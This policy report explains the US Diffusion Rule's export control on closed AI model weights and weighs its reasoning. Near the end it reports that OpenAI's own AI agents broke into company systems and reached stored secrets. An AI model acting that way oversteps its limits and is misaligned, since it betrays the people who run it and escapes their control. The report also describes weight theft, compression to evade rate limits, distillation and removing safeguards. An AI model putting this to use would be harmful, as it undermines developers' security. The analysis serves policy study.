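# Why the United States Moved to Control Closed AI Model Weights at 10^26 Training Operations

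## What the January 2025 rule decided

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on the export of advanced AI technology. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. The rule required a license to send the weights of closed AI models to any country if their training took 10^26 or more arithmetic operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a closed model is one whose developer does not publish them. The rule required no license for published weights and put no new restriction on using even the most powerful models over the internet.

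BIS issued the rule in the last days of the Biden administration. It was the first rule to restrict exports of model weights, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS never enforced the control and removed it from the regulations in November 2026.

### Weights, training and compute

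An AI model is a program that turns inputs into outputs through a long series of mathematical operations. Developers first design the arrangement of those operations, called the model's architecture, and write it in code. The program can then run, but its outputs are close to meaningless until the developers train it on large quantities of data. During training, an optimization algorithm measures how good the outputs are and adjusts the model's weights, which set how heavily the result of each operation counts.

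Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight, and the right answer for an input of 3 is 6. If the weight is 0.5, the model returns 1.5, which is too low, so the training algorithm raises the weight a little and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the weight settles near 2. The large language models behind chatbots have billions of weights or more, and the algorithm adjusts them together using an enormous amount of text.

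Training a model produces its weights, a very long list of numbers without which the model does not work. BIS singled out the weights for control because the other parts of a model are much easier to obtain. Architectures and supporting code are often public, or a competent outsider can reverse-engineer them, whereas producing the weights of an advanced model takes a huge training run. Once the weights exist, they are very easy to copy, and someone who steals them can immediately send them anywhere in the world.

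Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A small group of chips running for a long time can therefore perform as many operations as a large group running briefly. The threshold of 10^26 operations is a hundred trillion trillion. BIS gave only a rough sense of this scale, saying that training an advanced model occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months or more.

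A rough calculation supports that. US export regulations measure a chip's speed in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Morrison Foerster cites a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP equals about 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 TPP each. At 16 bits, a common length in training, that is about 990 trillion operations per second. One such chip would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 10,000 of them would need just under four months. These figures assume that every chip runs at top speed throughout, which does not happen in practice. At 40 percent of top speed, the 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months.

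In January 2025 the threshold was at the limit of what developers had built. BIS referred to models at 10^26 operations as the next generation, and knew of no model above the threshold whose weights anyone could download. It thought controlling models below the threshold would be useless, because they were already on servers around the world and some came from foreign developers. But leading developers were increasing the scale of their largest models severalfold each year. If compute grew fourfold a year, a developer whose largest model used a tenth of the threshold compute would cross the threshold in less than two years.

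### Open and closed weights

The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private but gives people access to the running model. Customers use it through a chatbot, or their own software sends it requests through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. They get the model's answers without receiving the weights, so the developer keeps some control over how the model is used. Developers of the most advanced models typically build in safeguards against requests such as help with making a chemical weapon, and someone who has the weights can remove those safeguards more easily than someone who can only send requests.

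Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. "Open" here refers only to the weights, so a developer may publish them and still keep the training data secret.

The rule treated using a model differently from holding its weights. Poland, for example, was not among the allied economies that BIS treated as low risk. A Polish company could freely use the strongest American model through an API, but it needed a license to keep a copy of that model's weights on its own servers, and BIS would ordinarily refuse one. If the developer published the weights, the company could download them freely. By controlling where weights were physically stored, BIS hoped to let people everywhere keep using advanced models while making the models harder to steal.

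### The vocabulary of export control

The legal basis for the Diffusion Rule is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the President to regulate exports of technology, chiefly through the Commerce Department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, describes how these controls work in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Commerce maintains a Commerce Control List of regulated items and can require a license to move them. Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The Diffusion Rule added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091.

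Items on the list can still be exported, though some exports require a license. Whether an exporter needs one normally depends on the destination, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tells exporters in its general guidance to consider who will receive the item and how they will use it. Most items can go to many destinations without a license. For the weights in ECCN 4E091, BIS started by requiring a license for every destination, then made exceptions.

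The requirement applied to exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. A US developer that copies its weights onto a server in Poland exports them. If the Polish recipient sends the file on to Chile, that is a reexport. If the recipient gives the file to another company in Poland, that is a transfer within the country, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines as a change in the item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A reexport can also happen inside one office, since guidance from the Bureau extends the term to the release of controlled technology, in one foreign country, to a national of another. For weights, the Diffusion Rule exempted people who worked for companies from the United States and the listed allies from this last provision.

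Those allies mattered because their companies could use a license exception that BIS created for model weights. A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item without applying for a license, if the exporter and the recipient meet stated conditions. This one was open to companies headquartered in the United States or in 18 allied economies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Eligibility depended on where the company was headquartered as well as where the weights were held. An American cloud provider could therefore hold controlled weights in its Polish data center if it took the security measures that BIS prescribed, but a Polish provider could not use the exception.

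The Polish provider could still apply for a license, but its application would face a presumption of denial, meaning BIS would refuse it unless the provider showed good reason to grant it. BIS said it set this strict policy because a single leak could do extreme harm and leaks were unusually likely. A terrorist group that obtained the weights might keep the model's full capabilities permanently, and the weights are a file that ordinary computers can store and send.

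Export-control officials use the term diversion for such a leak, in which a controlled item passes by theft, resale or transfer to someone not authorized to have it. BIS pointed to credible public reporting that Chinese companies had already bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not then cover. This is the main reason the license requirement for weights applied worldwide and not only to China. BIS saw some risk of diversion even when a vetted company in an allied country held the item.

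BIS most wanted to keep weights from Macau and Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule names Macau separately because it is not in the group. The license exception for weights did not extend to any of these places, even for the overseas offices of American companies.

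The rule also capped exports of AI chips to countries that were neither listed allies nor countries of concern. Each country's default cap through 2027 was 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 chips by the White House's conversion. Companies that passed a security review could install more, up to limits that BIS set about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected the most advanced models to need.

### Timeline

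- October 2023: President Biden issues Executive Order 14110 on AI, from which BIS later takes its definition of model weights.
- July 30, 2024: The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, also part of the Commerce Department, publishes a federal report on open-weight models.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the Diffusion Rule and gives companies until May 15 to comply.
- May 13, 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it.
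- November 19, 2026: A new BIS regulation takes effect and repeals most of the rule, including ECCN 4E091.

President Trump had withdrawn the 2023 policy soon after taking office, as Engadget reported in *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*. The Diffusion Rule remained in legal effect for longer. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced its rescission in a May press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), two days before companies had to start complying, but a press release cannot repeal a regulation. A year later, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect, even though Commerce was operating as if it had been repealed. The Bureau formally repealed it in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the agency had never enforced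 the rule.

### The three assumptions

BIS never enforced the control, so there is no record of licenses granted, refused or evaded to judge it by. The reasoning behind it is easier to test. BIS wanted the weights of frontier models to spread in stages, so that governments and developers would have time to understand each generation's risks and prepare safeguards before the weights were widely available. A license requirement at 10^26 operations could achieve that only if three assumptions about how AI would develop were correct.

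BIS used training compute to estimate a model's capability. It called compute "a reasonable proxy" for performance and cited research in which performance rises with compute when the architecture stays the same. It also acknowledged that better measures might emerge. If compute is a poor guide to capability, a threshold set at a fixed number of operations will cover some weak models and miss some dangerous ones.

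BIS also assumed that the next generation of models would make catastrophic misuse easier. It said that models below the threshold had already shown "concerning capabilities", and technical experts across the government agreed that models trained with 10^26 operations would significantly lower the barriers to activities that threaten national security. The dangers BIS had in mind included step-by-step help for non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons, and AI agents that could carry out advanced cyberattacks. If this forecast was wrong, the licensing requirement would have burdened developers for little gain in safety. The control would also have missed any danger that arrived in models below the threshold.

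The rule's remaining assumption was that open-weight models would stay behind closed ones. BIS judged that the best open models were less powerful at the time, partly because their developers had used less compute and partly because developers of closed models had private techniques for getting more capability out of the same compute. It did not predict how long this gap would last, but promised to keep watching. The control was useful only while the gap lasted because, as BIS itself reasoned, nobody would have reason to steal a closed model if a more powerful one were free to download.

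## How the control on model weights worked

The Federal Register notice that created the control had a preamble, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security explained its policy, and amendments to the export regulations, which were the part companies had to obey. The two parts conflict in several places, and some of the conflicts could have affected whether a company needed a license or was likely to get one.

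The heading of ECCN 4E091 covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations". Three technical notes explain how to apply those terms. Two other notes, numbered 1 and 2, exclude published models, some models built on them, and closed models less powerful than the best published one.

### What counted as weights and as training

"Parameters" meant any values that a model learns during training, including weights in the narrow sense and biases, which are constants added to the model's intermediate results. The entry did not cover a model's architecture or code.

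"Operations" meant the arithmetic in pre-training, the long first stage of training, and in any later training. This included fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a particular purpose. Collecting and cleaning the training data did not count.

The Bureau of Industry and Security included a worked example of the arithmetic, using a single-layer network in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, giving N = I × O weights. To process one training example, the network multiplies and adds once for every weight, for a total of 2N operations. Calculating how to correct the weights takes twice as many, or 4N. Each example therefore takes 6N operations, and training on D examples takes 6ND.

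Developers commonly use the same formula to approximate the count for large language models, with D as the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. By that formula, a model with a trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. Buying faster chips would not reduce the count, because it depended on the mathematics of the model.

Developers can also train a model on text that another model has generated. A company might therefore have avoided the control by using a very large model to generate training data for a smaller one and then exporting the smaller one. Under the third technical note, if more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished,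 the developer had to add the operations spent training that other model.

Suppose a company trains a small model with 3 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of them on private data generated by a closed model. Training the closed model took 8 × 10^25 operations, and generating the data took another 10^24. The total is 1.11 × 10^26, so the small model is over the threshold, even though neither model's own training reached it. If an open-weight model had generated the data, the total would be only 3.1 × 10^25. If several closed models generated the data, the developer counted the training of only the largest, and never counted the same operation twice.

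### Published models and models built on them

Note 1 excluded published weights from the control, however much compute had gone into them. It also excluded models made by further training a published model, as long as the additional training used no more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of a number defined in Note 2, whichever was higher.

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave the fixed part of this allowance as 2 × 10^25 operations. The regulation's figure of 2.5 × 10^25 fits the rest of the entry better, since it is exactly a quarter of the 10^26 threshold, and the preamble may contain an error.

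A model that exceeded the allowance lost the protection of Note 1 but did not automatically need a license, because the heading applied only if all of the model's training, including that of the original open model, added up to at least 10^26 operations. For example, if a company took an open model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations and doubled its training to 8 × 10^25, the result would exceed the allowance but still be free to export. The fixed allowance made a difference only for open models that had already used at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations, because a company that started with a smaller model and stayed within the allowance could not reach the threshold.

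### The Note 2 exclusion

Note 2 excluded some closed models above 10^26 operations, which allowed the effective threshold to rise without a new regulation. The government or the exporter would first identify the most capable published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of AI models). They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The control did not apply to any closed model trained with fewer operations than this estimate.

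Suppose the developer of the best open-weight model trained it inefficiently, using 3 × 10^26 operations, and published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26. The Note 2 figure would be 2 × 10^26, and a closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 would need no license. If researchers later published a method that halved the number of operations needed, the figure would stay the same, because the regulation provided that it should not fall as algorithms improved, so that exporters could rely on it.

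The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the preamble that it would require no license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". The regulation, however, had exporters compare numbers of training operations rather than the models' actual abilities. A closed developer with good private techniques could therefore have trained a model stronger than any open one without needing a license, as long as it stayed below the Note 2 figure. A poorly trained closed model could also have needed a license despite being weaker than the best open model, because it had used more operations. The first error is more serious because BIS believed closed developers did have such techniques.

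An exporter could decide for itself that Note 2 applied only if it relied on published BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. Otherwise, it could ask BIS to classify the model. The rule contained no starting figure, so until the government supplied one, a company training an open model further could be sure only of the fixed allowance in Note 1.

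### Which applications BIS expected to refuse

BIS imposed the worldwide license requirement for reasons of "regional stability", one of the standard grounds for US export controls. A second control, on anti-terrorism grounds, applied to Iran, North Korea and Syria.

The preamble contradicts itself on the presumption of denial. In one passage, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would apply the presumption to every application involving controlled weights. On the next page, it limited the presumption to destinations other than the United States and the 18 listed allies, which would get a presumption of approval instead.

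The regulation differs from both passages. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds an unofficial copy of most of the amendments, titled *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). In that copy, the presumption of denial applies to any end user whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is outside the listed destinations, regardless of where the weights will go. For other end users, the regulation sets no presumption of approval or denial.

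The differences between the preamble and the regulation would have mattered in some ordinary situations. An American company that wanted to store weights in Poland but could not use the license exception would have faced a presumption of denial under both passages of the preamble, but not under the regulation. A Polish company that wanted to store weights at its office in Paris could have expected approval under the second passage, since France was a listed destination, but would have faced a presumption of denial under the regulation.

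### The license exception and its security conditions

The only license exception for weights was Artificial Intelligence Authorization, or AIA. A company could use AIA without applying to BIS or notifying the agency. Companies that received AI chips under AIA had to sign a certificate about how they would use them. Recipients of weights did not, but they had to keep records and store the weights in a facility that met three sets of security requirements.

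The requirements came from a longer list that BIS had written for "validated end users", data center operators that it approved in advance to receive large numbers of chips. A company without this status could still use the exception for weights if its facility met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of the list. As worded, the regulation applied these conditions even inside the listed countries, so a German company could hold an American developer's weights in Germany without a license only if its facility met the same conditions as one in Poland.

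Paragraph 14 set the baseline for the building and its computers. The operator had to follow the security controls that the US government requires of cloud services handling its most sensitive unclassified data, a standard called FedRAMP High, and nine additional controls. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. According to the text in AGORA, the operator also needed:

- hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering;
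- procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips;
- server areas without windows;
- either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

Paragraph 15 dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on dedicated devices that no other organization used. For each interface with direct or indirect access to the weights, it had to work out how much data the interface needed to send, then monitor and cap the rate. If the permitted rate was high enough to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer only a narrow API, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model. The operator also had to secure that API against model extraction.

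The six-month test was strict. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits each take up two terabytes. A connection can send that much in six months at an average of about 127 kilobytes, or one megabit, per second, which is slower than most home broadband. Nearly every useful connection to the server would have exceeded this rate. In practice, the test would have confined outside users, and many of the company's own staff, to interfaces that could run the model but not copy files.

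Paragraph 18 required the operator to vet everyone with access to the data center or its systems and to run a program to detect insider threats. The operator had to check US sanctions lists for anyone who would enter the data center unescorted. It also had to exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another arms-embargoed country, and to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company headquartered in one of those countries.

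BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026 to comply with these three paragraphs, eight months after the deadline for most of the rule. In principle, a company could have used the exception from May 2025 before it had the required security in place.

### Foreign models, rented chips and APIs

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to control some models that foreign companies trained abroad, which a license requirement on American weights alone would have left out. Such a rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

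The control worked in two stages, applying first to chips and then to the model weights produced with them. Many advanced chips are made outside the United States, but an existing foreign direct product rule already placed chips made with certain US technology, software or equipment under American jurisdiction. The Diffusion Rule extended that provision to shipments anywhere in the world. It also added a provision for weights, which treated a data center as a "plant" and its chips and servers as major components of the plant. If those components were controlled under US rules, so were any weights above the threshold that they produced.

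A Polish developer could train a closed model in Poland, with no American staff or customers, and still need a US license to send the weights to Chile. The new provision did not restrict the developer's use of the model in Poland. Doing the final work on other chips, for example by fine-tuning the model or quantizing it (storing each weight with fewer bits), did not remove the license requirement. A model trained from the start on hardware outside US jurisdiction would have been exempt, but BIS considered this unlikely because it had found that many foreign developers of advanced models used chips made with US technology.

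Because of a small drafting error, the new provision refers to the paragraph on chips instead of the one on weights for its policy on reviewing license applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in the preamble that foreign and American weights would face the same policy.

A foreign company can also rent chips from a cloud provider in the United States, train a model there and take the weights home. BIS did not prohibit the training, but it added red flag 28 to its list of warning signs that a transaction may lead to an illegal export. Under this red flag, a provider helping to train a model above the threshold for a company headquartered outside the listed destinations should ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If so, the provider should apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. A provider that did neither risked aiding and abetting a violation.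 The preamble discusses only the American subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the red flag covers any customer with a headquarters or parent outside the listed destinations.

BIS was stricter about chips in other countries. According to the rules in AGORA, a validated end user could not train a controlled model outside the listed destinations without permission, or rent chips to an outside company for that purpose. The user could fine-tune an existing controlled model there, with up to 25 percent of the operations used in the original training. Companies that bought chips under the AIA exception also had to certify that they would not rent them to outside companies to train controlled models.

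BIS placed no new limits on access through APIs. It explicitly allowed validated end users to offer API access and to rent out chips for inference, which means running a trained model. It said it would prohibit these services abroad only if it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. Existing controls still applied, such as those on exports for use in weapons programs.

### Five cases

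Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and the Note 2 figure is too low to exclude the model. The other country in this example is Poland, which was not a listed destination.

The company first wants to copy the weights to its own data center near Warsaw to serve European customers faster. As an American company, it can use AIA there, and if the data center complies with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, it can copy them without telling BIS. A Ukrainian engineer on its permanent staff in Warsaw can also work with the weights, under the exemption for employees of American and allied companies.

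Next, a Warsaw cloud provider offers to buy a copy. A Polish provider cannot use AIA, so the sale needs a license even if the file comes from the American company's own data center in Poland. BIS would presume against granting one under the regulation and both passages of the preamble. Good security would not make the provider eligible for AIA, but it might help persuade BIS to grant a license.

The answer is less clear if the Warsaw provider belongs to a French group. The exception covered companies whose ultimate parent was in a listed destination, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in the preamble that nobody could use it to send weights to an entity headquartered outside those destinations. A cautious exporter would probably have asked BIS before sending the weights.

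A Polish bank that then wants to use the model through its API needs no license, whether the American company's servers are in Virginia or Warsaw. The bank could also fine-tune the model through the API if the company offered that service. If it asked to download the fine-tuned weights, it would be in the same position as the cloud provider.

If the company then publishes the weights, they are no longer controlled under Note 1, so the Warsaw provider can download them, and so can anyone in China. The security guidelines in AGORA end with a provision that nothing in them prevents the intentional publication of weights, data or code. Publication would also help the company's competitors. If this were now the most capable open model, and published methods could match it with 2 × 10^26 operations, the Note 2 figure would rise to 2 × 10^26, and every closed model trained with fewer operations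 would no longer be controlled.

The last case is an open model that a Polish company trains further and keeps private. How much additional training it can do under Note 1 depends on the Note 2 figure:

| Note 2 figure | 25 percent of the figure | Allowance under the regulation | Allowance under the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

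At the lower figure, the fixed allowance applies, and the discrepancy between the notice's regulation and its preamble could matter. Suppose the open model took 9 × 10^25 operations and the company adds 2.2 × 10^25, for a total of 1.12 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. The additional training is within the regulation's allowance, so the company is free to export the weights, but it exceeds the number in the preamble.

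At the higher figure, if the company started from the 3 × 10^26 model in the previous case, it could add 4 × 10^25 operations and remain exempt. If it added 6 × 10^25, it would exceed the allowance, and Note 2 would not exempt the new model because the total of 3.6 × 10^26 is far above the Note 2 figure. If it had used chips under US jurisdiction, it would then need a license to send the new weights abroad or to another Polish company. It could still run the model on its own servers, or avoid the license requirement by publishing the weights.

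## The case for licensing closed model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) spread its argument for the control across the preamble, among long passages about chips. The argument has six premises, which together lead to the conclusion that the government could make catastrophic misuse of AI less likely by deciding who may hold certain closed model weights, with little burden on everyone else.

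1. A model is useless without its weights. Whatever the developer gained from its data, chips and training methods ends up in them, so a control needs to guard only that one file.

2. Architecture and code are easier to copy than weights are to retrain. RAND (2024), an American research organization, explained why in *Securing AI Model Weights*. An engineer can memorize an architecture and walk out of the building with it, and many employees need to know it. Retraining the weights takes the data, the methods and a great deal of money. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Weights are also easier to guard, because most people who work with them never need to copy the file.

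3. Whoever holds the weights can remove the safeguards. The holder can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can no longer watch for suspicious patterns or close accounts. Open-weight models are easier to manipulate for this reason, a weakness covered in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Running a stolen model is also cheap. RAND's estimate in 2024 was less than half a cent for about 750 words.

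4. Anyone with a copy can send it anywhere at once, and nobody can recall it, so one diversion may be permanent. A smuggler who diverts a thousand chips has a thousand chips, which need a building and a power supply and eventually wear out. Someone who diverts one copy of a model can make as many more as they like, and so can everyone they send it to.

5. Countries of concern cannot train equivalent models without thousands of controlled chips. The United States already restricted chip sales to China, and a stolen file would let a Chinese developer skip the training that those restrictions were supposed to prevent. The two controls needed each other. If China could train equally good models at home, guarding American weights would achieve little, and if it could take finished weights, the chip controls would lose much of their force.

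6. API access gives the world most of the benefit without handing over the file. BIS did not think this was enough in every case. It expected that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and that foreign organizations with their own chips or models would find uses that American companies would miss. This is why it wrote a license exception and did not simply ban exports.

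The argument also assumes that the models are dangerous enough to be worth guarding, which depends on evidence about misuse. Of the six premises, the one about chips is the most open to dispute. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing overseas, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Chips therefore do hold Chinese developers back, but Moonshot was still using computers abroad in late 2026, four years after the first US chip controls, and even a complete cutoff would only slow it down. The premise is more convincing as a claim that China would take longer to train an equivalent model than as a claim that it could not train one.

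### Buying time

BIS planned a staged release to give governments and developers time to prepare for each generation of models. The plan required only a delay, and BIS did not expect to contain any model's weights forever.

Suppose a developer trains a closed model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Customers everywhere can use it from the day of release through an API with safeguards. The developer can watch for attempts at misuse and give security teams fuller access to find and fix flaws in widely used programs. If the weights leak on the first day, attackers start at the same time as defenders and have no safeguards to get around. If they leak a year later, the flaws the model finds most easily will already have been fixed.

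The delay helps less where defenses take a long time to build. Programmers can sometimes fix a software flaw within days, whereas developing a vaccine and the capacity to produce it can take years. BIS treated one generation of models as about 12 months when it set its limits on chip exports. Twelve months might be enough to improve computer security meaningfully, but it seems short for preparing against biological weapons.

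The control on closed weights had no fixed end date. Weights would stay controlled until someone published an equally capable model, which would free them through the Note 2 exclusion, or until BIS changed the regulation. BIS therefore had little control over how long each stage would last. A stage would give the government about as much time to prepare as open-weight developers took to catch up, and the developer of the closed model could end it at any time by publishing the weights itself.

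### Thieves do not apply for licenses

The argument's main weakness is that a license requirement restrains only people who obey the law. A foreign intelligence service that copies weights from a server in California is already breaking American law, and adding another offense is unlikely to deter it. The companies that would apply for licenses were mostly not the source of the risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself assessed that developers were keeping the most advanced closed models closely held.

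A defender of the rule can reply that it worked against theft indirectly, by reducing the number of places where a thief could find the weights and making those places harder to rob. Each lawful copy abroad gives a thief another building, network and staff to try. The license requirement let BIS keep copies out of facilities it did not trust, and the agency's security conditions protected the copies that companies held under the license exception.

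The few known leaks suggest that this indirect method has some value. By 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, of an irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time. In 2023, a copy of Meta's language model LLaMA appeared online while Meta was giving the model to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model from the French company Mistral leaked, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak seems to have needed a break-in, and checking recipients and their storage is a sensible precaution against such losses. But neither company was guarding its weights as tightly as developers guard their best closed models, so these cases may not show how a frontier model would leak.

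The reply is incomplete because the control set no security requirements for a developer's own servers in the United States, where the original weights would normally be. A developer could have secured those servers poorly without violating the control, and a thief could have targeted them first. RAND pointed out that a thief needs only one badly guarded copy, however well the owner protects the others. This is a good reason to regulate foreign copies, but it also means that regulating only those copies leaves the weights exposed.

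### How hard weights are to guard

Even abroad, how much the storage conditions helped would have depended on who was trying to steal the weights. For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff at leading AI companies. It identified 38 methods an attacker might use, ranging from cracking passwords and bribing employees to taking over the site by military force. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods, though mostly against other kinds of organization.

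The researchers then described five levels of security, each defined by the attackers it would probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a system at this level would probably stop | Examples of measures the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication, basic access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews of security |
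| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and insiders | Dedicated devices for weights, interfaces that resist copying, an insider-threat program |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | FedRAMP High, limits on data output enforced in hardware |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights |

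The storage conditions in the Diffusion Rule included all the measures listed here for level 3, and FedRAMP High from level 4. A facility that met them would probably have been hard for the terrorist group in BIS's example to breach, but there is less reason to think it would have stopped a determined operation by China. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

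The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the measures at level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave a system that holds weights. Some thought this would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others expected it to fail and to disrupt ordinary work.

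BIS relied on a limit of this kind in its six-month test for connections to the weights. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examines how a thief can weaken such a limit by compressing the file before sending it. If compression shrank the file to a tenth of its size, a transfer that would have taken six months would take about 18 days. An operator that calculated its limit from the uncompressed file would have set it much too high.

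There is little more recent evidence about developers' own security. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's scale to the techniques that developers use to improve their models. They think most leading developers might already take the measures at the lower levels, which match ordinary good practice in the industry. They expect the top two levels to require serious sacrifices in how a company works and perhaps government help. That is close to what RAND had found two years earlier. But *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the company's systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets.

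Thefts of model weights are hard to count because skilled intruders often go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed also said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. A short list of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that weights are safe, but it is not evidence that theft is common.

Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia could not normally make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and the scale to compete with OpenAI on price. A state or terrorist group that wanted the model for its own hacking or weapons work would need far fewer chips, because it would serve only its own requests. BIS feared these uses, and a shortage of chips is less of an obstacle to them than to selling access.

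### Copying a model through its answers

The largest documented campaigns to take capabilities from American models used distillation rather than weight theft. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a competitor can also do it to gain some of the stronger model's abilities while the weights stay on the owner's servers. RAND included distillation in its 2024 list of attacks, but most of its experts were very unsure how well attacks of this kind would work.

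Competitors have since tried distillation on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. Each account averaged roughly 700 exchanges, which might not look unusual for a business customer. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread the requests over many accounts and mixed them with other customers' traffic. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours.

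In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies that Anthropic had accused, and believed the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and said it had made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. Moonshot, they said, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

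These accounts deserve some caution. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and has long supported export controls. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 early that year. The list therefore cannot be accurate for the original R1, though it may be for later versions. The scale of the copying is better established than its benefit. Just Security, a national security law journal, notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much capability a campaign yields, and that the gain probably varies with the ability being copied.

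Distillation is still a serious problem for the argument for licensing weights because it relies on API access, which the rule did not require a license for. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a rival could gain dangerous abilities without those safeguards and without obtaining the weights. The storage conditions required some operators abroad to secure their APIs against model extraction, but a developer serving the same model from within the United States had no such duty.

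A defender of the control can answer that theft would be much worse than distillation. Someone who distills a model gets an imitation, has to train it, and must come back for each new version, which gives the developer a chance to notice and cut off the accounts. A thief gets the whole model and can keep it permanently. This seems right, so weights are worth guarding even if distillation continues. But the more of a model's ability a rival can get through an API, the less it gains by stealing the weights, and the less a weights control can prevent.

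Anthropic instead argues that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so the campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. This is a reasonable argument for controlling chips, but it offers little support for controlling weights.

A rival can also learn developers' techniques without stealing the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways this knowledge can leak, including casual conversations and conference talks. Unlike weights, it is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company cannot lock it in one place. Stolen weights can also reveal some of these techniques, which gives developers another reason to guard the weights. But a rival that learns a more efficient training method some other way can produce comparable weights with fewer chips.

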